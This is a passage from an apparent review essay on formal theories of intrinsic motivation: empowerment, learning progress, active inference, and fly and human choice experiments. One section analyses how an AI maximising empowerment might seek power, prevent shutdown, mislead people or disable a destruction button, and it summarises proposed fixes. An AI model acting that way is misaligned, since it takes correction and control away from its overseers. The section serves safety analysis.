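$$R = \log q(g \mid s_{t+1})$$

Simulated bodies have learned to run, hop and flip this way, with no other reward. But DIAYN picks skills at random, so it explains how an agent could acquire several skills but not why it would prefer one at a given moment.

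For performing well, Lintunen and colleagues chose RIG (Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals). The agent learns a compressed description of what it sees, draws a goal $g$ from the space of such descriptions, and loses points for its distance from that goal:

$$R = -\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(g)\rVert$$

The full version can also weight some kinds of distance more than others. If the agent could choose the goal with the highest reward, it would choose the situation it was already in, where the distance is zero. RIG avoids this by drawing goals from a learned distribution, so the reward affects how the agent pursues a goal but not which goal is selected.

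Growth is usually measured by learning progress, the recent change in how well an agent does at a goal. An older program by Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and colleagues grows by gaining new skills instead. Whenever it detects a striking event, such as a light coming on, it adds a skill for making the event happen again. The reward for reaching the event shrinks as the program learns to predict it. This is a neat account of where new goals come from, but the programmers decided which events were striking.

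### A child with switches, a piano and two puzzles

A child has just moved house. She can press a panel of unfamiliar light switches, play one of four tunes on the piano, do a puzzle she knows well, or return to a new one.

Pressing a switch always lights something, but she gets the lamp she meant only a quarter of the time and isn't improving. Her four tunes are easy to tell apart by their endings, and her share of correct notes has risen from 80% to 85%. She always finishes the old puzzle. On the new one she placed 10% of the pieces at her first attempt and 40% at her second. With made-up but reasonable numbers for how much each action changes what she sees or hears, the rewards are:

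| Definition | Switches | Piano | Old puzzle | New puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing effects (RIDE) | **5.0** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Using a skill (VIC, in bits) | 0 | **2** | 0 | 0 |
| Performing well (distance, as in RIG) | −0.75 | −0.15 | **0** | −0.60 |
| Growing (change since last attempt) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | **0.30** |

The switches score 5 because each changes the room by 10 units and she has seen the result four times. They score 0 for skill because she is guessing. The outcome is equally random whichever lamp she means to light, so nobody could work out her intention from it.

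She would choose a different activity under each definition, and the definitions also differ in what they predict next. The switches get less interesting each time, and the new puzzle stops being rewarding once she can do it. The tunes keep giving her 2 bits, and the old puzzle keeps giving her a perfect score, for as long as she likes. Only two of the four definitions predict that she will get bored, and neither uses a set point. A need for growth would also explain why a pianist who has mastered one piece looks for a harder one.

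A designer could add the four rewards together, but they come in different units, so the child's behaviour would depend on how each was weighted. Lintunen and colleagues point out that learning progress fits parts of three definitions, and count this in the theory's favour. This is modest support, because it shows that one mechanism could produce several of these experiences, but not that one does in people. They made their matches by comparing texts with formulas, and they call for experiments. The comparison also shows that the verbal theory assumes certain abilities, since an agent can want competence in any of these senses only if it can recognise its own effects or tell its skills apart.

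### Twenty rewards and nine flies

Testing such formulas requires a record of what an animal does when nobody gives it a task. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, used recordings from nine fruit flies. Each fly walked on a floating ball in the dark, with its head fixed in place and no reward. Activity in one brain region 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted the turn's direction with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

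The researchers trained versions of a simulated fly, each with only one of 20 intrinsic rewards. Seven of the rewards were forms of curiosity, three rewarded variety of experience, and ten were forms of competence. Every tenth of a second, the fly chose one of seven preset movements, such as turning left or grooming. After training, each version completed nine half-hour runs on a virtual ball.

DIAYN was the best match. Nine of the 20 versions never turned, or turned in only one direction. Some of the results were:

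| | Left turns | Right turns | Direction predicted from earlier internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | 82.1% |
| VIC | 0 | 160 | not measurable |
| Empowerment, "forward" version | 10,212 | 4 | 50% |
| Empowerment, "potential" version | 63 | 4,850 | 50% |
| Empowerment, "gain" version | 0 | 134,808 | not measurable |
| Empowerment, "process" version | 0 | 0 | not measurable |

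DIAYN's turns were more predictable than the flies', but in both cases internal activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as well as earlier movement did. DIAYN also matched the differences between individuals. It kept one skill for each run, and some skills favoured left turns while others favoured right, much as individual flies did. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow one fairly fixed strategy, with strategies varying across the population.

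But a lasting preference for one side could account for much of the prediction. The analysis pooled turns from all the flies, and always guessing each fly's usual side would score about 61% on these counts. DIAYN's network has similar information because it receives the label of its current skill. The simulated body's raw signals alone predicted 79.1% of turns. Predicting turns within a single run would show whether the activity reflects a coming turn or just a lasting preference. The team that made the recordings attributed part of the flies' preferences to small asymmetries in how each fly was mounted.

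The failures are also hard to interpret. Kutscher and colleagues trained each version only once. Their VIC chose skills at random, which removes the part of the method that ranks skills, and received its reward only at the end of each five-second stretch.

We can learn little about human competence from these results. A fly turning in the dark is not choosing between activities such as playing the piano and solving a puzzle, and the simulated flies' preset movements left them little to master. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that a different kind of reward, based on exploring with a model of the world, predicted zebrafish behaviour. Researchers can apply the same method to people by training agents on rival rewards and comparing them with behaviour not used in the training.

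### Empowerment: control over what comes next

The four versions that failed in flies all use empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005 to measure how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. If a television remote has eight buttons that each bring up a different channel, its owner has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment. If the remote breaks and the channels change at random, she has none, even though the screen changes as much as before. This gives empowerment an advantage over rewards for new information, which can leave an agent stuck watching random noise.

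In symbols, the empowerment of a situation $s_t$ over the next $k$ steps is

$$\mathcal{E}(s_t) = \max_{p(a)} \big[\, H(S_{t+k} \mid s_t) - H(S_{t+k} \mid a, s_t) \,\big]$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how varied the situations the agent might end up in are, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the actions $a$ are known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. VIC's reward, averaged over many attempts, estimates the same kind of quantity for whole skills instead of actions.

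Some evidence suggests that people care about both terms. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) reports that children and adults are sensitive to controllability and variability when they intervene to find out what causes what.

An agent's empowerment depends on what it could do, even if it never does it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of two agents in locked rooms, only one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment even if it never opens the door. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) connects empowerment with the wish for money, status and strength, all of which widen what a person can do. This single measure might explain why people pursue all three before they know what they will use them for.

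### Does an agent that wants control seek power?

The same feature makes empowerment worrying as a goal for a machine. Empowerment has no set point, and doubling the number of outcomes an agent can reliably bring about always adds one bit. An agent with this goal also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would then control nothing.

The usual argument for why agents seek power is that resources help them achieve almost any goal. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that an agent may also seek control as a direct result of maximising empowerment. Such an agent will, almost by definition, prefer the region with more options when two regions offer the same immediate reward.

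They make the stronger claim that as a learning agent's behaviour approaches that of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly for any reward, it also comes to maximise empowerment. But their equations show an estimate of empowerment approaching its true value. An agent could estimate its empowerment perfectly and still have little control, so the result doesn't show that every good planner will move towards situations with more control. The case against rewarding a machine for its own empowerment doesn't depend on that.

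One reply is to reward the machine for how much control people have. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents behave selfishly or altruistically depending on whose empowerment they maximise. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. The assistant learns to write the stretches of code that a language model can easily predict, then stops and leaves the next real decision to the programmer, without having to work out what she is trying to build.

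Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the reply furthest. They object that classic empowerment ignores whether people can actually attain goals, given the mistakes they make. Their measure of a person's power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

where $C_g$ is the chance that she would attain goal $g$ if she had it, with a discount for delay. The sum covers every goal she might have, so the machine needn't know which one she does have. Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. If she would succeed only half the time, the sum is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ and she has none.

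A machine that maximised classic empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. A machine that maximises this measure stops adding options when more would lead to too many mistakes, which happens at about six for a moderately careful person in the model. In another example, the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the machine asks for confirmation once before acting.

It also matters whose control the agent is rewarded for increasing. Yang and colleagues simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. In 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the set-up, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than they would have had with a reference assistant. A more capable assistant didn't always do more damage. The assistant had no reason to harm the bystander, but its reward didn't count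 the bystander's loss.

Heitzig and Potham would count everyone, giving most weight to those with least power:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets how strongly the measure favours equality. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each score 1, while a pair with 1 and 3 bits scores only 0.68. This gives the machine a reason to notice the bystander, provided that its model of the world includes them.

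The power-seeking objection still partly applies. By Heitzig and Potham's own analysis, the machine might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them cooperate. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham suggest making it plan as if it might start acting at random at any time. This would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it, which would in turn weaken its reason to protect itself.

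## Learning progress: how robots and people choose what to practise

Growth leads more directly than the other three kinds of competence to a rule for what to practise next. The rule is to choose the goal with the most learning progress, which is the one at which performance is changing fastest. Roboticists adopted it because a robot left alone could try any number of things, many already easy and many impossible, with nobody to tell it which were which. Experiments have since tested whether people choose the same way.

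### Calculating progress

An agent has to estimate its progress from recent successes and failures. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, do this by comparing two successive windows of $l$ attempts at each goal. If $C_i(n)$ is the share of successes in the latest $l$ of $n$ attempts at goal $i$, then

$$LP_i = C_i(n) - C_i(n-l)$$

The agent chooses goal $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

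where $N$ is the number of goals and $\varepsilon$ is the share of choices it makes at random.

Suppose the woman with the piano has three things to practise: a scale she has mastered, a passage she is getting better at, and a chord too wide for her hands. She looks back over windows of ten attempts and makes 30% of her choices at random. The last column shows what would happen if she favoured whichever she had recently failed most often.

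| Goal | Successes, earlier ten | Successes, latest ten | Progress | Chance of choosing it by progress | Chance of choosing it by failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (mastered) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Passage (improving) | 3 | 7 | 0.4 | 80% | 26% |
| Wide chord (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 64% |

The formula uses the absolute change in her success rate, so she also returns to things she is forgetting. If her successes on the scale dropped from ten to six, she would practise it as much as the passage. The random choices let her notice when her success rate on a goal starts to change after staying flat.

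An agent that seeks out its own errors gets stuck on the chord because those errors never go away. An agent rewarded for novelty gets stuck on random noise in the same way, because noise is always new. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) explains that seeking error or uncertainty can work very well when everything is learnable and equally noisy, since an error then marks a gap in the agent's knowledge. But a robot in an ordinary room also makes errors that practice cannot remove.

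Learning progress has a milder version of this weakness. Suppose she swaps the chord for guessing coin tosses. Her true progress is zero, but her scores in two windows of ten will differ by about 0.18 on average through luck. That is enough to give coin tosses nearly a third of her practice. With windows of 100, the false progress shrinks to about 0.06, but she takes much longer to notice that she has mastered the passage. Colas and colleagues acknowledge this kind of delay in their agent, which can keep practising goals it has already mastered.

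### From reaching points to stacking cubes

Baranes and Oudeyer designed SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity) for robots that can produce the same result in many ways. A robot that experiments with its joints may find ten ways to push a ball forward and never push it sideways. With SAGG-RIAC, the robot first picks a goal from a space of outcomes, such as positions for its hand, and then looks for movements that achieve it.

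Such a space contains infinitely many points, so the program divides it into regions and tracks progress in each. It scores each attempt by how much of the distance to the goal remained at the end, and measures a region's progress by comparing the earlier half of its recent attempts with the later half. Typically, 70% of goals come from regions chosen in proportion to their progress and 20% from anywhere in the space. For the remaining 10%, the program also picks a region based on progress, then sets a goal close to the one the robot did worst on there.

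In one test, a simulated arm with 15 joints could reach only about a hundredth of the space from which its goals were drawn. SAGG-RIAC was the only one of four methods that learned efficiently. A version that picked goals at random spent most of its time trying to reach points beyond the arm's range. But when the space was 400 times the size of the reachable area, SAGG-RIAC did worse than random joint movements. Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a person still has to set rough limits on the goal space.

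Ignoring the sign of the change can also mislead the robot. In a run with a smaller space, it spent an early period almost entirely on points it couldn't reach. Some of its newly drawn regions were mostly out of reach but included a small part where it had already done well. Its average performance in those regions fell as it tried the rest of them, and the program counted the fall as progress.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) broadened the idea of a goal. In their goal-exploration process, the agent generates a goal by picking a reward function that scores a whole stretch of behaviour. A goal can therefore be "move the ball to the left while using little energy" as well as "put the hand here". The agent also stores the outcome of every attempt, so if it tries to push the ball right but sends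 it left, it can reuse that attempt when the goal is to push left.

They tried this on a real robot arm with two joysticks in front of it. One joystick did nothing. The other steered a second, toy robot, which could hit a ball, and the ball's movements set off lights and sounds. The arm had 15 sets of goals, one per object, but it could not affect eight of the objects. Each goal was a five-second path for one object. In 80% of its choices the program favoured objects on which it was making progress, and otherwise it picked at random.

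Only the robots that chose among many kinds of goals found the light and the sound. Robots that pursued only goals for the ball explored no better than one that moved at random, because they never learned to use the joystick. Pursuing easier goals helped robots make progress on harder ones. Attempts to move the first joystick led the arm to the second about 5% of the time, while attempts to position the hand almost never did. Attempts to move the second joystick moved the toy robot about 15% of the time.

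But robots that picked objects at random explored about as well as those that followed learning progress. This may be because the arm recorded what happened to every object, whichever one it was aiming for, so a poor choice of goal did little harm. Each of these methods was also run only three times, which is too few to reveal a modest advantage. The experiment is good evidence that having varied goals helps, but it provides hardly any evidence for ranking them by learning progress.

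CURIOUS gives better evidence for the ranking. Its simulated arm has two cubes on a table and four kinds of goals: reach a point, push a cube, pick up a cube and place it somewhere, and stack one cube on the other. The program uses the formula above to choose a kind of goal, then picks a random target, such as a position for the cube. It uses the same probabilities to decide which past experience a single neural network should learn from. To keep its estimates accurate, the agent spends 10% of its attempts testing itself on random goals. It worked through the four kinds roughly in order of difficulty, although nobody had specified the order.

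Colas and colleagues compared the agent that followed learning progress with an otherwise identical one that chose goals at random, running each ten times. Once both had learned to handle the cubes, the researchers shifted the arm's perception of one cube. The agent that followed progress regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 attempts, 45% fewer than the 78,000 the random agent needed. Its advantage also grew as the researchers added impossible goals, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach. With seven kinds of impossible goals and four achievable ones, an agent choosing at random spends about 64% of its attempts on impossible goals.

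### Monsters and their favourite foods

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested the rule on people in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. They recruited 400 adults online, paid each a dollar regardless of performance, and analysed the 382 who seemed attentive. On each turn, a participant chose one of four families of monsters, saw a member of that family and guessed which of two foods it liked. The screen then showed whether the guess was right.

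The families differed in difficulty. In the easiest, the monsters varied in one feature, which determined their taste in food. In the second, they varied in two features but only one mattered, and in the third both mattered. In the fourth, the computer assigned foods at random, so there was nothing to learn. Participants played 15 compulsory rounds with each family and then 250 rounds of their own choosing.

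The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 to choose whatever they liked. The two groups divided their free rounds as follows:

| Family | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one relevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features, both relevant | 23.2% | 22.2% |
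| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People who were told to learn spent more than a third of their time on the family that nobody could learn. The instructions had promised a test on all four families, which implied that there was something to learn in each, so this choice may not show a failure to follow progress.

Ten and colleagues counted a family as mastered when someone got at least 13 of 15 guesses right. Of the 196 people who were told to learn, 88 (45%) mastered all three learnable families, as did 52 of the 186 who weren't (28%). Many people, then, set out to master all three without being asked. Among the rest, those told to learn fell short because they tended to choose families that were too hard for them, and the others because they tended to choose families that were too easy.

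To find out what guided these choices, the researchers gave each family a score:

$$U_i = w_{PC}\,PC_i + w_{LP}\,LP_i$$

$PC$ is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with that family, and it measures competence in the sense of performing well. $LP$ is the absolute difference between the share correct in the first ten of those rounds and in the last nine, which overlap by four rounds. The higher a family's score, the more likely the model is to choose it. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each person, leaving out 17 people who had mastered nothing.

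They compared models by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The model with both signals averaged 492, against 693 for random choice, and beat the models with only one signal. It was the best model for 71% of the people who were told to learn and 74% of the others. An AIC of 492 means that the model typically gave about a 38% chance to the family a person chose, compared with 25% for random choice. Each person's next-best model was about 22 points worse on average, or roughly a 36% chance, so the second signal improves predictions reliably but only slightly.

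Competence and progress seem to affect choices differently. On average, the weight on competence was negative among people who were told to learn, meaning they favoured families they were getting wrong, and positive among the others. The weight on progress was about the same in both groups. Ten and colleagues also identified people whose choices depended mainly on one signal. Those who sought low scores increasingly chose the random family after about 80 rounds, while those who followed progress mostly didn't. About 64% of the progress-followers mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who sought low scores. The theory predicts this, although people who quickly work out the hard family also have more progress to follow.

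The paper's results show more clearly that people *monitor* progress than that they pursue it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in both, so many people must have had negative weights, meaning they preferred families where their performance was steady. A model with a progress term fits these people better too. The measure of progress is also noisy. Someone guessing at the random family would appear to make progress of about 0.14 on average, more than someone who had mastered the easiest family and made no mistakes.

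### Progress before the first success

When a person has tried 400 different combinations on a three-digit lock without opening it, her success rate is still zero and so is her learning progress, but she has ruled out 40% of the possibilities. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of progress "latent learning progress". An agent infers latent learning progress from what it knows about the problem and what it has already tried, so the estimate can rise before performance does.

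They tested the idea with an online game in which 175 students played alchemists. The game had six potions, each made from two or four ingredients chosen from a set of four. The order mattered and no ingredient could appear twice, so a two-ingredient potion had 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion had 24. The screen showed how many ingredients each potion needed, so players knew how hard it was. A flask filled if the recipe was right and stayed empty if it was wrong. After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, players chose which potion to try in each of 144 rounds. They received course credit but no bonus for success, and nobody told them to learn all the recipes.

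The game also had a hidden structure:

| Potion | Ingredients | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Two each | Unrelated to each other |
| 3 | Four | The recipe for 1, then the recipe for 2 |
| 4 | Four | Unrelated to 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Two potions | Potion 1, then potion 2 |
| 6 | Two potions | Unrelated to 1 and 2 |

Potions 3 and 4 were nominally equally hard, but a player who spotted the pattern could solve potion 3 much sooner. On average, players needed 16.7 attempts to learn potion 3 and 22.1 to learn potion 4. They chose potion 4, the unrelated one, more often than potion 3 (21% of rounds against 18%), probably because it remained unsolved for longer. Players also preferred harder potions, choosing each four-ingredient potion in about 19% of rounds and each of the others in about 15%.

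Molinaro and colleagues compared five models of how players chose. All of them included recent performance. The figures below are estimates of how much of the group each model describes best:

| Signals in the model | Share of players |
|---|---|
| Performance only | 0% |
| Performance and standard learning progress | 12% |
| Performance and latent learning progress | 63% |
| Performance and shared recipes | 4% |
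| Performance, latent progress and shared recipes | 22% |

Models that include latent progress account for about 85% of the players. The researchers measured latent progress as the share of recipes a player hadn't yet tried for a potion, which falls with each new attempt and drops to zero once the player finds the right one. Averaged over all players, the fitted weights were about −4.0 for performance and −2.8 for the share of untried recipes, so players avoided potions they could already make and favoured those they were close to solving.

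Suppose a player has solved one two-ingredient potion, has tried 9 of the 12 recipes for another, and has tried only 2 for a third. Leaving aside the model's gradual updating, the solved potion scores −4.0, the nearly solved one −0.7 and the barely explored one −2.3. The model then chooses them 3%, 81% and 16% of the time, respectively. Standard learning progress can't separate the two unsolved potions, because the player has failed at both every time. *Latent learning progress (LLP) guides hierarchical goal selection in humans*, a set of slides on the same experiment by Collins, Oudeyer and colleagues, marks the first success as the point where standard learning progress starts to register.

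Simple habit could also explain the apparent preference for nearly solved potions, because many players stuck with one potion until they had solved it, and each attempt left fewer recipes to try. Molinaro and colleagues checked this by adding a tendency to repeat choices to every model. The model with latent progress still did best, with a share of 70%. It also did best when they required three successes before counting a potion as solved.

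The model may still overestimate how well players remembered their attempts. Someone who never repeated a failed recipe would find a four-ingredient potion in 12.5 attempts on average, and someone guessing with no memory would need 24. The average of 22.1 for potion 4 suggests that many players repeated their failures, unless that figure includes practice after the first success. Players might have been following a rough sense that they were getting closer, which the exact count only approximates.

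The game also suited latent progress because each recipe either always worked or never did. A single failure therefore ruled out a possibility, and performance jumped from zero to perfect. Performance in the monster game improved more gradually, so players could notice the improvement. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and people may use whichever signal is available.

Some players wanted neither kind of progress. The researchers sorted the students into four groups by how they played, and the eight students in one group kept making the same few potions they had already mastered. They succeeded in 67% of their free rounds but scored 46% on a final test that covered all the potions. A player with a similar habit explained, "I used the one that let me win each time." A theory based only on growth does not account for these players. Researchers have since given the alchemy game to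 language models, whose choices are discussed later.

### What the rule leaves out

In all of this work, the learners chose from options that someone else had set. Colas and colleagues defined the four kinds of goals by hand, and Forestier and colleagues told their robot which objects to consider. Players chose from four families or six potions. The robots generated their own targets, such as a point to reach or a path for a ball, but only within spaces that an engineer had supplied. Learning progress therefore explains much more about how an agent ranks goals than about where they come from.

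An agent needs even more information to compute latent progress, because it must know roughly how many possibilities there are. A player who knows there are 24 recipes can count how many remain, but a novelist can't count the plots left to try. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is specific to the game and that a general definition is still missing.

The rule also identifies what an agent can learn, but not whether it is worth learning. If the woman with a free afternoon is improving quickly at a game on her phone, the rule ranks the game above the piano piece, where she has been stuck for a month. It gives the landlord's letter no weight, because the letter is useful to read once but rereading it is not practice. It also gives her no reason to play the piece for friends after she has mastered it.

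A designer could reduce this problem by using learning progress only within the need for competence. The agent would then decide whether to practise partly from its other needs, and use learning progress to choose what to practise. That would get the letter read, but it wouldn't settle the choice between the phone game and the piano, because both offer competence and the game offers it faster. To prefer the piano, the agent would need some other reason to care about music.

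## Certainty and meaning: information gain and making sense

A need for certainty, unlike learning progress, gives the woman with a free afternoon a reason to open her landlord's letter, because it may tell her whether she will have to move.

Active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, is the most developed formal account of such a need. An active-inference agent has a model of how hidden facts about the world produce what it sees and hears. Its preferences are probabilities, with no separate reward. It treats the situations it wants as likely and acts to make them come true. In this theory, someone who likes to be warm expects to be warm, and puts on a jumper when she isn't.

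### Looking before choosing

The agent ranks plans by their expected free energy, $G$, and prefers low values. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) writes it as

$$G(\pi) = -\,I(s; o \mid \pi)\; -\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o)\big]$$

The first term, information gain, is how much the agent expects the observations $o$ from plan $\pi$ to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state $s$. The second measures how well those observations match its preferences $p(o)$. Definitions differ in detail, and *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) traces the differences to which part of the agent's model the preferences replace.

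Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, the woman can open only one, and a note names the right door. She values the prize at 2 more than an empty room, which here means she treats it as about seven times as likely ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). Reading the note takes time, which she values at $-0.5$. The table shows $-G$, so higher is better, and each sum lists information gain first.

| Situation | Act at once | Read the note first |
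|---|---|---|
| Both doors equally likely | 0.69 + 1.00 = 1.69 | 0.69 + 1.50 = **2.19** |
| She is 90% sure of the left door | 0.33 + 1.80 = **2.13** | 0.33 + 1.50 = 1.83 |
| Equally likely, but the note costs 1.2 | 0.69 + 1.00 = **1.69** | 0.69 + 0.80 = 1.49 |
| She can take a sure prize worth 3 instead | 0 + 3.00 = 3.00 | 0.69 + 2.50 = **3.19** |

She should read the note when she has no idea where the prize is, but not when she is already fairly sure or when the note costs too much. Information gain doesn't affect the order in these cases, because opening a door also reveals where the prize is. An agent that cared only about prizes and planned ahead would choose the same way.

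In the last row, she will take the sure prize whatever the note contains, so reading it can't help her choose. She reads it anyway, because knowing is worth 0.69 and reading costs 0.5. This is curiosity in the ordinary sense, and whether she acts on it depends on how strong her other preferences are. If all the prizes and costs were ten times larger, reading the note would cost 5, knowing would still be worth 0.69, and she would not read it.

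*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives a similar reversal for an agent that can consult many cues but is unsure how much to trust them. Beyond a certain number, the downside of consulting another cue outweighs the information it brings, so the agent should stop looking and act.

Information gain differs somewhat from the need for certainty in Psi theory, whose tank fills whenever a prediction comes true. Someone who watches the sun rise as she predicted would fill her tank but gain no information, because she was already sure it would rise.

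### Do people pay for information?

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, gave 25 people a task much like the two doors. In each of 120 rounds, participants looked for apples along one of two paths. The safe path always gave 6 apples. The risky path gave between 0 and 12, and tended to give more in some rounds than in others. In some rounds, participants could first give a ranger one apple to find out which kind of round it was.

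Most people asked, and an active-inference model fitted their choices better than two reinforcement-learning models did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the active-inference model better captures people's inclination to explore.

But a person who cared only about apples would also ask, because asking increased the average number of apples they got. The published odds imply that the risky path gave 9.6 apples on average in generous rounds and 2.4 in stingy ones. Someone who knew these averages would get 6 apples a round without asking and 6.8 with asking, after subtracting the ranger's fee. Raising the fee to two apples would make a better test, because asking would then lose apples on average and only curiosity would favour it.

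The fitted model also had separate adjustable weights for preferred outcomes and for two kinds of uncertainty. The reinforcement learners had no adjustable bonus for information and might have done as well with one. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Active inference and the two-step task*, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) re-analysed four sets of human data from another decision task and found that active inference described two of them better.

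### Why not sit in a dark room?

If brains try to avoid surprise, people should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss this "dark-room problem" in the form of a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

The usual answer is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that expectations can be innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, or learned. Suppose a woman's model assigns a probability of 1% to spending the afternoon in the dark and 50% to spending it in daylight. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 4.6 for the dark room and 0.69 for daylight. She leaves the dark room because it is more surprising than daylight for a creature like her. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes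 that a bat might expect to be in the dark.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, answer with information gain instead: an agent that minimises expected free energy over the long term will leave the room to learn what is outside. This works until the agent has learned all it can. The information term is then zero everywhere, and only the agent's preferences keep it out of the room.

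Sun and Firestone (2020) object that people dance, ride rollercoasters, donate to charity and read poetry, and that not all of this is useful exploration. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that agents are optimists who predict good outcomes, such as a full stomach, and then act to bring them about. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that *optimism* is a misleading word for this. The same mechanism would lead an agent that expected to sit in the dark to go there, and we would not call that agent optimistic.

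*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that would stay wherever it expected the least surprise if it preferred the events its model predicts best. Its designers avoid this by changing a scaling parameter so that the agent favours actions likely to improve its model.

The reply from built-in preferences answers the dark room objection, but it explains people's goals only if something else explains the preferences. If a theorist can add "expects to ride rollercoasters" to the model whenever someone rides one, the theory will fit any behaviour. Klein goes further in *What do predictive coders want?*, arguing that the solutions available to purely predictive models either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation.

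### Preferences that someone has to supply

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, acknowledge that someone usually has to specify the preferences in advance, and that doing so amounts to designing a reward function. To test how much the choice of preferences matters, they had agents cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one, without knowing at first what their actions did. Some agents had only the far corner as a goal, while others also had an intermediate goal for each step. The researchers also varied whether a preference was "hard", with nearly all its probability on one square, or "soft", with some on nearby squares.

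Agents with hard intermediate goals all reached the corner from the eighth attempt on. Agents with only the final goal failed more often, but they discovered all six shortest routes and learned more about the grid, so they might cope better if someone blocked a route.

The agents without intermediate goals were also strangely attracted to plans that failed. The theory measures how far a plan's predicted result is from the preferred one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the preference puts 92% on the goal and 1% on each of the other eight squares, a plan that certainly ends on a wrong square scores 4.6, but a plan whose ending the agent can't predict at all scores only 1.9. Lower scores are better, so the agent prefers an unfamiliar plan to one it knows will fail. This encourages it to try new routes, but the effect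 comes from how the preference is scored, separately from the reward for information.

Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that some of people's strongest expectations, such as those about the state of the body, are innate. Others grow strong because a person keeps repeating an action or adopts them from parents and friends. The ranking of these expectations isn't fixed, so a hunger striker can let a belief outweigh the body's need for food.

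The enactive tradition in cognitive science offers a more basic source. As *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) describes it, a living thing has to keep itself alive, so events can be good or bad for it before anyone assigns a reward. This explains why food matters to an animal, but it explains less well why poetry matters to a person.

### Agents that learn to like what they see

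Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, built agents that acquire their preferences by habit. The agent first learns a model of its world. It then counts how often it meets each situation, and the more often it meets one, the more it prefers it:

$$d_i \leftarrow d_i + \alpha\, s_i \qquad\qquad P(i) = \frac{d_i}{\sum_k d_k}$$

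Here $s_i$ records whether the agent met situation $i$, $d_i$ is the running count, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $P(i)$ is the resulting preference. Suppose an agent can see a grey wall and two coloured floors, and starts with a count of 1 for each and a learning rate of 1. If it sees the wall eight times and each floor once, its counts become 9, 2 and 2, and the wall gets 69% of its preference.

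In a small simulated room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls, the agents learned to prefer looking at the walls. An agent that started right next to a wall stayed there, so its preferences had led it to a situation very like the dark room.

In a flat world of ice and holes, the agents' behaviour depended on how often the researchers rearranged the map. When the map never changed, the agents kept to a small area. They explored most when it changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they ignored the changes and headed for one of two favourite places.

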